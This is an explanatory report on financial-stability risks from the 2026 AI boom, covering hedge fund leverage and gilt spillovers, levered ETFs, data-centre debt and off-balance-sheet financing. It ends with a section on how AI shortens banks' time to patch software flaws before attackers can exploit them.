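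AI shares were still recovering on 1 December, when the S&P 500 closed at 7,404, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later the index fell about 1.5%. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributed the drop to a report that the chipmaker Nvidia was delaying its quarterly accounts, and to worries about OpenAI's revenue targets. The fall erased the week's gain, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

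Shares can fall in price without becoming better value compared with bonds, if bond yields rise at the same time. In the earlier example, an index with a CAPE of 40 had an excess yield of 0.5 percentage points. A 10% fall in its price would cut the CAPE to 36 and raise the excess yield to about 0.8 points. But if bond yields after inflation also rose from 2% to 2.3%, the excess yield would return to about 0.5 points.

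## Could borrowed money spread a fall in AI shares to other markets?

The FPC feared that hedge funds holding AI shares bought with borrowed money would respond to losses by selling government bonds as well as shares. There is good evidence that borrowing makes a fall in share prices worse. The evidence that it would spread the fall to gilts is weaker, because the gilt market kept working both when hedge funds sold bonds in spring 2026 and when AI shares fell that autumn.

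### How losses force a hedge fund to sell

A hedge fund usually borrows from a prime broker, a bank that lends money and securities to hedge funds and handles their trades. The fund puts in its investors' money, and the broker lends the rest and keeps the shares as security for the loan. The broker sets a margin requirement, the minimum fraction of the position's value that the fund's own capital must cover. It revalues the shares every day. If the fund's capital has dropped below the requirement, the broker makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities at short notice. If the fund can't meet the call, the broker can sell the shares.

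Suppose a fund has £100 million of capital, borrows £300 million and buys £400 million of AI shares. Its assets are four times its capital, so its leverage is fourfold. The shares then fall by 10%.

| | Shares | Loan | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £400m | £300m | £100m | 4 times |
| After a 10% fall | £360m | £300m | £60m | 6 times |
| After selling £120m of shares | £240m | £180m | £60m | 4 times |

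The fund's leverage has risen to six because its capital has shrunk while its loan has stayed the same. To get back to four, it has to sell £120 million of shares, a third of what it has left, and use the money to pay down the broker's loan.

New cash from investors would reduce leverage much more than the same amount raised by selling assets. If investors put in another £30 million and the fund used it to repay part of the loan, leverage would return to four without any sales. A fund with spare cash can therefore avoid selling after a fall that would force another fund to sell.

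The broker's tolerance for risk matters as much as the fall in price. In this example, a broker that allowed leverage of up to five would require £60 million of sales, while one that became worried and cut the limit to three would require £180 million.

The sales can also lead to more sales. If selling £120 million of shares pushed the price down by another 2%, the fund would lose £4.8 million on the shares it still held and have to sell about £14 million more. Other funds with the same shares would also lose money, and some would get margin calls. Stephen Blyth, an external FPC member and former trader, told the Treasury Committee that this could become a "negative spiral". He said that volatile markets worried him only when borrowing amplified the swings.

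If the fund failed to sell in time, a 25% fall would wipe out its capital, and the prime broker would bear any further loss. The fall in the Bank's crash scenario is almost twice as large.

### Record borrowing, crowded into chipmakers

Hedge funds' equity prime brokerage balances were at a record high in the summer of 2026. Using information from supervisors, the Bank of England estimated that they had grown by around 40% worldwide in a year. Funds can also get leverage through derivatives, which the Bank calls synthetic leverage. In one such contract, a bank pays the fund any gains on a set of shares, and the fund pays the bank any losses plus a fee. The Bank's *Opening remarks July 2026* (2026), for the press conference on the report, said that UK banks were providing more synthetic leverage to hedge funds and lending them more against shares.

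The 40% growth in borrowing does not necessarily mean that each fund was taking more risk for its size. If the shares in the example had risen by 10% instead, the fund's capital would have grown to £140 million. To keep its leverage at four, it would have borrowed another £120 million, increasing its loan by 40%. Rising prices therefore explain some of the growth in borrowing, perhaps a lot of it. This is only partly reassuring, because the larger fund would have to sell £168 million of shares after a 10% fall, compared with £120 million before, and other investors would have to buy them.

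The Bank also heard from people in the markets that hedge funds' positions had become more concentrated in particular sectors, such as semiconductors, while AI shares were rising. Some of this came from momentum trading, which means buying shares because they have been rising and selling them because they have been falling. If prices fell, many of these funds might therefore sell shares in the same few chipmakers in the same week, when the usual buyers were trying to sell too.

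### Funds that multiply the daily return

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is an investment fund whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. Most equity ETFs hold the shares in an index. A levered ETF uses borrowing or derivatives to deliver a multiple of an index's daily return, so if the index rises or falls 1% in a day, a twofold fund aims to rise or fall 2%.

To do this, the fund has to adjust its holdings every day. A twofold fund with $100 of investors' money needs $200 of shares. If the index falls by 5%, the shares are worth $190 and the investors' money falls to $90. The fund now needs only $180 of shares, so it sells $10 worth. If the index instead rises by 5%, the fund has $210 of shares and $110 of investors' money, so it buys $10 more. It buys after prices rise and sells after they fall, which makes both movements larger.

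The amount that a levered ETF has to trade is:

L(L − 1) × assets × return

Here L is the fund's multiple, "assets" means the investors' money at the start of the day, and "return" is the change in the index. The trade is the difference between the value of shares the fund needs after the market moves, L × assets × (1 + L × return), and the value it holds, L × assets × (1 + return). The same formula gives the hedge fund's sales of £120 million in the earlier example (4 × 3 × £100 million × 10%). The hedge fund has some choice about when to sell, but the ETF follows its rule every day.

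Leveraged US equity ETFs held about $200 billion in June 2026. If all of them aimed for twice the market's daily return and the market fell by 5% in a day, they would have to sell $20 billion of shares (2 × 1 × $200 billion × 5%).

This estimate is simplified, and actual sales could be higher or lower. Threefold funds would have to sell three times as much as twofold funds with the same assets. Funds that bet against the market would add to the selling, since a multiple of −1 gives the same result in the formula as a multiple of 2. Sales would be only $10 billion if the Bank's $200 billion counted all the shares behind the funds, not just the investors' money. Investors who bought more of the funds after a fall would also offset some of the selling.

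Ordinary equity ETFs in the United States held about $15 trillion, 75 times as much. They have a multiple of 1, so the formula gives zero and a fall in prices does not force them to trade. But their investors can still withdraw money, and withdrawals of only about 0.13% would match the $20 billion. Levered ETFs therefore look like a fairly small problem relative to the whole American market.

Leveraged funds could matter more for AI shares, because the funds that hold them had grown especially fast. If twofold funds had $50 billion of investors' money in chipmakers and those shares fell by 15% in a day, the funds would have to sell $15 billion of shares in a few companies. The Bank heard that small private investors were the main holders of these funds. Those investors don't get margin calls and can't lose more than they paid, but the funds have to sell shares after a fall even if their investors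 don't sell.

The Bank said that similar dynamics had built up before the sell-off in summer 2024 and that volatility had been "substantially amplified". Japan's Nikkei index fell by 12% on 5 August that year and recovered much of the loss the next day. The episode is good evidence that leverage can turn a modest shock into a violent one, but the quick recovery makes it weak evidence of lasting harm. Blyth considered hedge fund borrowing the bigger of the two problems, though he called the growth of both "remarkable".

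### Why a loss on shares could lead to sales of gilts

A fund's losses reduce the capital behind all its investments. For example, a fund with £100 million of capital that holds £200 million of AI shares and £600 million of gilts has eightfold leverage. A 10% fall in the shares costs it £20 million. To return to eightfold leverage on its remaining £80 million, it has to sell £140 million of assets. Although the loss came from the shares, the fund may well sell gilts, because the market for them is large and chipmakers' shares have just become cheap.

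The Bank found from trade records and surveys that many hedge funds were active in both markets. It did not say how many, or how much they held in each. Its staff have asked fund managers how large a loss they would accept before starting to sell, and use the answers to simulate how trouble might spread.

Gilts are vulnerable to this because hedge funds hold so many with borrowed money. In a common strategy, the cash-futures basis trade, a fund buys a gilt and sells a futures contract, an agreement to deliver a gilt later at a price fixed today. Asset managers and insurers often prefer futures to gilts, so futures can cost slightly more. If the gap is 10p on a £100 gilt, a fund that used only its own money would earn 0.1%, while one that put in £2 and borrowed £98 would earn 5% on its £2, before interest.

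Hedge funds take out these loans in the repo market. Their net borrowing there reached nearly £100 billion in November 2025, and a small number of funds accounted for over 90% of it, according to Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage ratio changes*. Trouble at only a few funds could therefore affect the whole market.

The closest precedent for a fall in share prices spreading to government bonds is the "dash for cash" of March 2020. Share prices crashed at the start of the pandemic, and investors sold even government bonds to raise money. The Bank lists this among the episodes that exposed the dangers of finance outside banks. But the pandemic hit almost every market at once, so losses on shares were probably only one reason for the bond sales.

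### The test in spring 2026

When war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, many hedge funds held investments that would pay off if central banks cut interest rates. Investors came to expect higher rates instead, and the funds sold American, British and other European government bonds.

The Bank compared their gilt sales with those of autumn 2022, when pension-linked investors caused a crisis in the same market. Many pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which hold gilts, often with borrowed money, so that the schemes' assets rise and fall with the cost of the pensions they have promised. In late September 2022, the yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 percentage points in a few days, according to Markets Media's *How did a small corner of the pensions industry threaten financial stability*. Because the prices of existing gilts fall when yields rise, the LDI funds'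 capital shrank, and their lenders demanded cash. Once the funds had used up their reserves, they had to sell gilts to reluctant buyers or ask the pension schemes for money. The Bank had to intervene to stop the spiral.

The Bank of England gives enough detail to set the two episodes side by side, counting the 2022 sales as 100:

| | Autumn 2022 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sellers | Pension funds and insurers | Hedge funds |
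| Value of gilts sold | 100 | About 200 |
| Interest rate risk sold | 100 | About 125 |
| Time taken | One week | One month |
| Margin calls on interest rate derivatives | About £13 billion | About £0.4 billion |

The margin calls for 2026 cover 27 February to 9 March, the first days of the war.

Hedge funds' gilt sales in 2026 were twice as large by value as the sales of 2022, but only about a quarter larger when measured by the interest-rate risk that buyers took on. Much of what the funds sold was shorter-term debt, whose price moves less when interest rates change. If yields rise from 5% to 6%, a two-year gilt loses about 2% of its value and a 30-year gilt about 14%. The 2026 sales also took about four times as long, so buyers had to absorb less than a third as much risk in an average week.

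Speed mattered because banks that buy gilts from one customer to sell to another can hold only a limited amount at a time. In 2022 customers tried to sell more than the banks could hold. In 2026 asset managers, insurers, pension funds and some other hedge funds had time to decide that gilts had become cheap enough to buy.

Money was also easy to borrow. Money market funds, where companies and investors keep spare cash, lent a record amount in the gilt repo market, and repo rates stayed close to the Bank's own interest rate. The LDI funds held larger reserves than in 2022 because regulators had required them to. Pension funds and insurers also gained on contracts that protect them from inflation, which helped keep margin calls low.

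Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts was £100 billion in December. The funds reduced it by about 40% by mid-April, in an orderly way, but by late June it was back to around £85 billion.

This is evidence that the gilt market can cope with heavy selling by hedge funds. It is weaker evidence that the market could cope during a crash in AI shares, because the funds did not have to cover large losses on shares while selling bonds.

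### What could be different next time

Cheap and plentiful repo lending kept the market functioning in spring, but the Bank does not think anyone can count on it in a worse crisis. In an earlier exercise, the Bank asked banks, funds and insurers how they would respond to an imagined market shock. The banks worried that borrowers might not repay them, so they said they would lend for shorter periods, ask for larger haircuts and be choosier about customers. Many hedge funds and LDI funds said they would have to close positions funded by repo if banks cut that lending.

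Since that exercise, hedge funds have gone from being net lenders of cash in the gilt repo market to being net borrowers. Much of their borrowing lasts between one night and one week, so a nervous bank can withdraw its money within days by declining to renew the loans. And if lenders raised the haircut from zero to 2%, a fund borrowing against £10 billion of gilts would have to find £200 million in cash or sell some of the gilts, even if their price had not moved.

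The spring sales also involved little unwinding of the basis trade. The funds mostly closed bets on short-term interest rates, while positions in long gilt futures stayed high. The trades that depend most on cheap repo have therefore not been severely tested recently.

The Bank also can't be sure that the investors who bought gilts in spring 2026 would buy again. Hedge funds seem to have bought some of the gilts that LDI funds sold in 2022, and pension funds and insurers bought from hedge funds in 2026. This works as long as the two groups don't have to sell at the same time. But hedge funds and LDI funds both borrow against gilts, many with similar maturities, so a shortage of repo lending could force both to sell at once.

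Pension funds are also becoming less eager to buy long-term gilts. Many schemes that promise a fixed pension have closed to new members, and they need fewer bonds that mature decades from now as their existing members age. The gilts that pension and LDI funds bought in 2018 had an average of about 25 years left to run, compared with about 14 years for those bought in 2026. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the new mix of investors had probably allowed governments to borrow more while making the market more leveraged and arguably more fragile.

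Lenders have some reason to be wary of hedge funds from offshore financial centres. Bank of England staff used banks' own estimates of how likely their customers are to default, and found that these funds were riskier than other non-bank investors in UK markets and that their risk was more volatile. The pattern was clearest for funds linked to the Cayman Islands.

### What the Bank cannot see

The Bank says it has a limited view of who ultimately owns gilts. Its data on funds based outside the UK are incomplete, and it has only partial information on the risks hedge funds take. Its figures for share derivatives may miss many hedge funds, because only those based or managed in the UK have to report. They may also miss loans that a bank makes through a foreign branch of its group. Definitions vary between sets of rules, which makes the figures hard to combine.

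These gaps affect the link that worries the FPC. For example, a Cayman Islands fund might buy shares in American chipmakers with a loan from a broker in New York, and gilts with a repo loan from a bank in London. The Bank of England could see the London loan but might not see the New York one, so it could not tell how close a fall in chip shares would bring the fund to selling its gilts. The London bank might not be able to tell either.

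The Bank talks to fund managers to fill the gaps. This helps, but what managers say when markets are calm may be a poor guide to what they would do in a crash, especially if their lenders made the decision for them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, is examining how much information authorities have about leveraged trading in government bonds. British authorities are also trying to make their reporting rules consistent. Until that work is finished, the FPC can explain how losses on AI shares might reach the gilt market but cannot say with much confidence how large the effect would be.

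### Hedge funds in the autumn sell-off

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 partially tested the FPC's warning. Hedge funds made heavy losses in October and cut their leverage at the fastest pace since March (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*). In the first week of November, funds that specialise in shares reduced their risk faster than at any time in over a decade (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*). By 23 November, hedge fund leverage was at a five-year low (Hedgeweek, *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*).

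This selling did little harm to other markets, probably in part because the funds' losses were modest. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff* put them at just over 3% for the week ending 20 November. A fund with fourfold leverage that lost 3% of its capital would have to sell only a little over 2% of its assets to keep its leverage steady. Some funds will have lost much more than the average. Morningstar reported that the Bank still thought losses on shares could lead international investors to sell government bonds in a more severe shock.

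Hedge funds' losses on French government bonds were a clearer example of losses spreading. The funds had built up concentrated positions in the bonds and lost money when French yields rose in September and October. Some managers responded by reducing their investments elsewhere, including in the gilt repo market, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*. The FPC feared this kind of behaviour, although in this case it began with bonds, not AI shares, and the Bank of England found that it had little effect on gilts.

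Sarah Breeden also said in October that "the source of the shocks are bond markets" and that these shocks were now more likely to spread. HedgeCo.Net's *Bank of England’s Breeden Warned Hedge Funds’ Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026) paired her remarks with an IMF estimate that hedge funds' gross assets had grown from about $4 trillion in 2013 to $13 trillion by early 2026. If she is right, losses could also spread from bonds to AI shares, because a fund that loses money on government bonds might have to sell its AI shares.

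According to the Bank's November report, hedge funds' borrowing against gilts had fallen somewhat since July but was still high by historical standards. Their overall leverage was at a five-year low, but their retreat in the autumn was mainly from shares. Banks and other dealers had doubled their net repo lending to the main non-bank investors, including pension funds, LDI funds and hedge funds, from £100 billion in 2023 to £200 billion.

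Many of these loans had no haircut, and large hedge funds, pension funds and LDI funds received a disproportionate share of them. Several smaller banks required no haircut on any of their gilt repo loans. Blyth told MPs that as a trader he would have liked no haircuts and "unlimited leverage", but as a regulator he thought some minimum was entirely appropriate. Unless it holds other security from the same customer, a bank that lends £100 against a £100 gilt has no protection if the borrower fails and the gilt's price drops before the bank can sell it. Such a bank has good reason to stop lending at the first sign of trouble, when hedge funds would most need the money.

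## Can the debt behind AI data centres be repaid?

The hyperscalers can probably repay their own bonds, because they make large profits from businesses such as advertising and office software. Smaller data centre companies, and the separate companies that own data centres and rent them to the hyperscalers, are less certain to repay because their income often depends on a few tenants. The hyperscalers have also promised to pay so much in future rent and guarantees that a fall in demand for AI could strain them and the weaker borrowers together.

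### Why AI companies began to borrow

Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its running costs and investment. If a company has $100 billion left after running costs and spends $60 billion on data centres, its free cash flow is $40 billion. If it doubles that spending to $120 billion, it is $20 billion short and has to use savings, sell new shares or borrow.

Big technology companies used to owe less than other American companies because they could pay for their growth themselves. *Financing the AI boom*, a January BIS bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), found that AI investment was becoming too large for these companies to fund on their own. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the BIS put the five largest hyperscalers' AI investment at more than $1 trillion across 2025 and 2026, and said it was outpacing their earnings and free cash flow.

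According to the Bank of England, analysts' forecasts of how much the hyperscalers will invest in 2028 rose from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to over $1 trillion by July 2026.

Some of the money comes from selling shares. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026. Selling shares is safer for the financial system than borrowing, because a company doesn't have to repay its shareholders. But new shares dilute the existing owners' stakes, and companies may not want to sell them when prices are volatile. Morgan Stanley estimated that more than half of the outside money needed for data centres from 2026 to 2028 could come from debt.

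The Bank's July figures showed the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow falling, and analysts expected it to keep falling. In October The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. This does not put either company close to failing, because a profitable company can usually restore its cash flow by building less. But the hyperscalers have signed a great many long leases and purchase contracts, which limit how far they can cut back.

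### Bonds and private loans

The largest part of the borrowing is in investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The five hyperscalers owed 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt at the end of 2025, but they accounted for over 15% of the new bonds sold between January and early May 2026. If they kept up that pace, their share of outstanding debt would slowly climb towards 15% as older bonds matured.

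The hyperscalers sold more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and their sales about equalled the British government's gilt sales over the same period. Barclays expected them to raise $240 billion in the bond market in 2026. The six biggest American banks typically raise $150 billion to $170 billion a year from comparable bonds.

High-yield bonds pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. AI companies issued 41% of new US high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that refinanced older debt. At the end of 2025, they made up 1% of JP Morgan's index of such bonds. A saver in a high-yield fund could therefore end up lending much more to AI companies without choosing to.

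Private credit funds negotiate directly with borrowers, so they can write terms for an unusual project, such as a data centre still waiting for electricity. The Bank cited an OECD estimate that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated a much lower share. They calculated that AI companies owed almost 8% of outstanding private credit loans, or just over $200 billion.

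The difference between new and existing loans cannot explain this gap, because Aldasoro and colleagues put AI's share of new direct loans in 2025 at only about 4%. They may have missed many data centre projects, because they counted companies that a data provider classifies under AI, big data or cloud technology. Both estimates show fast growth, but AI's share depends heavily on what one counts.

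### How a company can use a data centre without owning it

A company's balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes. In an off-balance-sheet arrangement, a separate company, often called a special purpose vehicle, owns the data centre and owes most of the debt. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common version:

1. A hyperscaler and some investors, often including a private credit firm, set up the vehicle. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake.
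2. The vehicle borrows from private credit funds and other large investors, and buys or builds a data centre.
3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease or promises to buy computing capacity, and may add a guarantee.
4. The vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders.

Meta owns 20% of the $27 billion Hyperion data centre, the private credit firm Blue Owl owns the other 80%, and the project raised money from bonds that last about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). The arrangement spared Meta most of the upfront cost.

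The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", because a company that has promised to pay rent for many years is in much the same position as one that has promised to repay a loan. One difference is that some leases let the tenant leave early, in which case the vehicle has to find another tenant or sell the data centre.

Lenders can ask for a residual value guarantee, a promise that the building or equipment will be worth at least a certain amount. Suppose a vehicle still owes $20 billion when its tenant leaves, and the tenant has guaranteed a value of $16 billion. If the data centre sells for $10 billion, the tenant pays the vehicle $6 billion and the lenders lose the remaining $4 billion.

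The arrangement can suit both investors and hyperscalers, because pension funds and insurers want a steady income for decades and a hyperscaler may not want to own every building it uses. But a reader of the hyperscaler's balance sheet may underestimate how much the company could have to pay, especially if it has made similar promises to dozens of vehicles.

### Money that goes in a circle

In circular financing, a company invests in its own customer, which uses the money to buy the company's products. A longer chain, with invented figures, could work like this:

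1. A chipmaker pays $4 billion for a stake in an AI developer.
2. The developer agrees to rent computing from a data centre company for $2 billion a year for five years.
3. The data centre company shows this contract to lenders, borrows $7 billion at 8% interest, and spends it on the chipmaker's chips.
4. The developer pays its rent. The data centre company uses about $1.75 billion of it each year to repay the loan with interest.

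The chipmaker reports $7 billion of sales, the data centre company has a customer for five years, and the lenders receive every payment on time. But for the first two years the rent comes from the chipmaker's own $4 billion, so it can be paid even if the AI developer sells nothing.

From the third year, the developer needs customers or new investors. If it finds neither and stops paying, the data centre company still owes about $4.5 billion, and its lenders can claim some two-year-old chips. The chipmaker loses the value of its stake and probably some future orders. It may also have to compensate the lenders. Makers of AI chips often guarantee the resale value of chips that secure a loan, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the US Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*.

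Suppliers can legitimately help their customers to buy, as car manufacturers do, and a chipmaker may understand the demand for AI better than a bank does. If the developer in the example wins enough customers, it can repay the loan and the investment will look shrewd. But investors and lenders could mistake the supplier's money for demand from outside the industry, and so lend too much. The Bank's July report did not estimate how much AI revenue depends on circular deals.

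Poor disclosure makes this mistake easier to make. According to The Next Web (2026), the BIS warned in its June annual report that companies rarely explain the terms of such deals properly and might pledge the same asset several times. If two lenders each believe they can claim the same $1 billion of chips, at least one has less protection than it thinks.

### Debt that lasts longer than the chips

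A loan is safer if the borrower repays it before the thing it paid for wears out, which is why few people would take out a 25-year loan to buy a car.

Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 6% to buy AI chips and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments. It can choose a loan of five or ten years.

| | Five-year loan | Ten-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | $23.7 million | $13.6 million |
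| Still owed after three years | $43.5 million | $75.8 million |
| Still owed after five years | Nothing | $57.2 million |

If the chips are useful for five years, the ten-year loan leaves the company owing $57.2 million on equipment that no longer earns anything. The five-year loan avoids this, but the chips must earn about $10 million more each year to cover the payments. A company that is unsure of those earnings will prefer the longer loan, which moves some of the risk to its lenders.

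So far, most long-term AI debt has paid for buildings and their facilities, according to the Bank of England. These last longer than chips, though a data centre can also become outdated if it cannot house the latest ones. The risk that debt will outlast what it paid for could grow as companies borrow more for equipment, which by a common rule of thumb accounts for three-quarters of the cost of a new data centre. JP Morgan estimated that AI chips might need more than $2 trillion of funding over the next five years. The investors with the most money to lend usually prefer bonds that last longer than chips.

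Nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful. In 2026 computing power was so scarce that companies were still paying for older chips, which suggests chips may stay useful longer than pessimists expect. But a new generation of chips that did the same work with much less electricity could make the old ones uneconomic within a couple of years.

Private credit loans to AI companies last 4.7 years on average, so they fit the life of the chips better. But a borrower that has not earned enough to repay its loan by the due date has to find a new lender, possibly after lenders have lost confidence in AI.

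The lease determines who loses money if a data centre becomes obsolete early. If a hyperscaler must pay rent for 20 years, it bears the loss. If it can leave after five, the vehicle's owners and lenders bear most of the loss, unless they have a guarantee.

### Lenders who cannot see their total exposure

The FPC warned in July that a lender may not know how much of its money depends on AI. An insurer might list a hyperscaler's bonds under technology, a data-centre lending fund under private credit, and an electricity company's bonds under utilities, even though an AI downturn could hurt all three.

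Off-balance-sheet financing makes total debt harder to work out, because the money comes from many kinds of lender and the contracts are often private. A fund may also need to know whether it would be repaid first or last, and whether the guarantee it relies on has exceptions.

The Federal Reserve's November report gave some idea of who bears the risk. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt funds and business development companies (American funds that lend to smaller businesses) hold the riskier parts of data centre developers' debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data centre developers, AI-related vehicles, private credit and utilities. Not all of this exposure depends on AI, because private credit funds and utilities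 have many other customers.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said such opacity could worsen a sell-off "as it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who cannot tell which funds have lent to a failing data centre may pull money out of all of them. Healthy businesses that borrow from those funds would then find it harder to get a loan, even if they had nothing to do with AI.

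Something similar happened in 2008, when investors could not tell which banks held bad mortgage debt. The BIS said in June that a sudden change in how investors price risk could disrupt credit markets as badly as that crisis did. Most private credit funds, however, lock in their investors' money for several years, so unlike banks, they aren't exposed to sudden withdrawals. But some funds for ordinary savers do allow withdrawals, and by July several had restricted them because too many people wanted to take their money out.

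### The reasons for confidence

Most of the hyperscalers had credit ratings of AA- or above in July, among the highest that rating agencies award, and had little debt for their size. Investors bought their bonds eagerly, and credit spreads in the US investment-grade market stayed low even as the hyperscalers sold record amounts.

The Bank also found little evidence in July that AI borrowing was crowding out other companies or governments. Crowding out happens when one group borrows so much that others cannot borrow or have to pay more interest. For example, if savers have $100 billion to lend and AI companies suddenly want $30 billion of it, a supermarket chain may have to offer a higher interest rate to get its usual loan.

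The boom was not especially large by historical standards either, at least at first. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that American spending on data centres and chip factories had reached about 1% of GDP by mid-2025. Relative to the economy, investment had risen half as much as in the dotcom boom, and less than a fifth as much as in Japanese commercial property in the 1980s or Australian mining in the 2000s. AI companies accounted for only about 5% of the average private credit fund's lending. The researchers judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate.

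Aldasoro and colleagues also found two reasons for caution. The dotcom boom was fairly small too, but the slowdown after it was worse than after any of the other five past booms they studied. And private credit funds charged AI companies almost the same interest as other borrowers, with an average spread of 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.1. The funds saw little extra risk in AI companies, even though shareholders expected unusually high profits from them. The researchers concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the profits.

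Low spreads are also weaker evidence than high ratings or profits, because they reflect investors' confidence, and the FPC worries that investors might change their minds. Its members thought the small amount of AI debt outstanding at the start of 2026 had limited the immediate danger, but expected this protection to weaken as borrowing grew.

### What had changed by December 2026

The FPC was more worried in its November report. The Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said it was making trouble in one part of the global financial system more likely to spread to another. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), another BIS bulletin, had likewise noted in late October that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were funding a rising share of AI infrastructure.

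Morningstar reported that the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is well above Barclays' projection of $240 billion, although the two figures may cover different companies. AI companies as a group, including chipmakers and data centre operators, were borrowing more than the British government.

The $305 billion is about 8% of investment-grade bond issuance worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). July's figure of 15% covered only the US market, so the two figures do not show a fall in the hyperscalers' share.

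The Federal Reserve, which counted more kinds of borrower and debt, found that companies had issued over $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds issued by American non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023.

Both central banks also added up promises that do not appear as debt:

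| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Over $3 trillion, excluding debt | Just over $4 trillion, including debt |
| Companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle | The hyperscalers |
| Promises counted | Leases that have not started, purchase contracts and guarantees of resale value | Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities |

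The two totals are closer than they look. Barr expected the seven companies in the American count to have more than $800 billion of ordinary debt by the end of the year, which would bring their total to about $4 trillion. However, the lists of companies differ. According to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, the Bank's November list of hyperscalers included SpaceX as well as the five companies in its July report.

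Neither figure forecasts losses. A company that signs a lease gets the use of a data centre in return, and a company that gives a guarantee may never have to pay out on it. The Federal Reserve also counted future payments at face value. At an interest rate of 5%, a company can cover a $1 billion payment due in 15 years by setting aside about $480 million today.

Rent and guarantees would cost the hyperscalers most when demand for AI was falling and they could least afford them. The Bank said these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue.

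Lenders had begun to separate strong borrowers from weak ones. Spreads on American investment-grade bonds had hardly changed, but those on high-yield bonds had risen slightly, according to 樊. The Bank also found that lower-rated AI borrowers were paying wider spreads. Wider spreads are healthy if they stop doubtful projects early, but they raise borrowing costs for companies that have already built data centres and need new loans.

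The evidence on crowding out had also become less reassuring. The Bank still saw only limited effects on wider markets, but it suspected that AI investment was helping to push up interest rates. If so, other borrowers were already paying more interest because of the boom.

In September and October the Federal Reserve asked 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and other firms about the main risks to the financial system, and 87% named AI, up from 50% in May, Lichtenberg reported. Their concerns about AI included share prices and cyberattacks as well as debt.

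The Bank expects AI companies to need more finance in 2027, from a wider range of lenders. Much of the existing debt is less than a year old, and many of the data centres it pays for have not opened. On-time payments so far are therefore weak evidence that borrowers will be able to repay once tenants can leave and the chips are old.

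## Will attackers or defenders gain more from AI?

Attackers will probably gain more over the next few years, because they can use a new AI model immediately, while a bank has to test each fix before installing it. By December 2026, authorities in South Korea and India had linked AI to stolen data and unauthorised payments at financial firms. These attacks did not disrupt the wider financial system, and investigators mostly described familiar weaknesses.

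### How a bank repairs a weakness

Suppose someone finds a flaw in a program that reads PDF files, and a bank uses the program in its mortgage application system. The bank's staff then have to:

1. confirm that the flaw is real and not a false alarm
2. judge how much harm it could do
3. find every system and service that uses the program
4. give the job to the right team
5. get a patch from the supplier, or write one if the software is the bank's own
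6. test the patch
7. install it in the live system without breaking anything else

The Bank of England describes a similar process and warns that each manual step becomes riskier for a bank as attackers get faster. The third step can be slow because a large bank may use the program in dozens of systems, some run by suppliers.

Banks could take their time partly because of a custom among security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and waits before publishing it, often for as long as 90 days if the flaw is serious. This delay, which no law requires, gives the maker time to write a patch. Even after publication, attackers usually had only a description of the flaw. They needed more time to turn it into a working exploit and adapt it to a particular bank.

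Suppose the maker releases a patch on day 80, the researcher publishes the flaw on day 90, and attackers then need three weeks to write an exploit. A bank has 31 days to install the patch before anyone can use the flaw against it.

Banks also relied on serious flaws being rare enough for their staff to assess each one, deal with the most dangerous first and leave the rest for a routine update.

### Why the time is shrinking

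A patch shows attackers which part of the software was faulty. The ESRB says frontier AI models can reportedly work back from a patch to a usable exploit in much less than a day. In the example, the bank would then have until day 80 or 81, not day 111. The ESRB calls these periods "unpatchable time windows", because nobody can properly test and install a patch in an important system that quickly.

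The time before the patch may shrink too. If a researcher's AI model can find a flaw, a criminal's model may find the same one while the maker is still repairing it. Researchers could reduce this risk by waiting less than 90 days, but the maker would have less time to write a good patch. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* uses the term "patching gap" for the underlying problem that flaws are much easier to find and exploit than to repair.

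The ESRB acknowledges that it had limited data on how the models perform outside tests. An attacker who has an exploit also still has to reach the faulty system. A bank can sometimes disconnect that system or restrict who can use it until the patch is ready, though customers may lose a service for a while.

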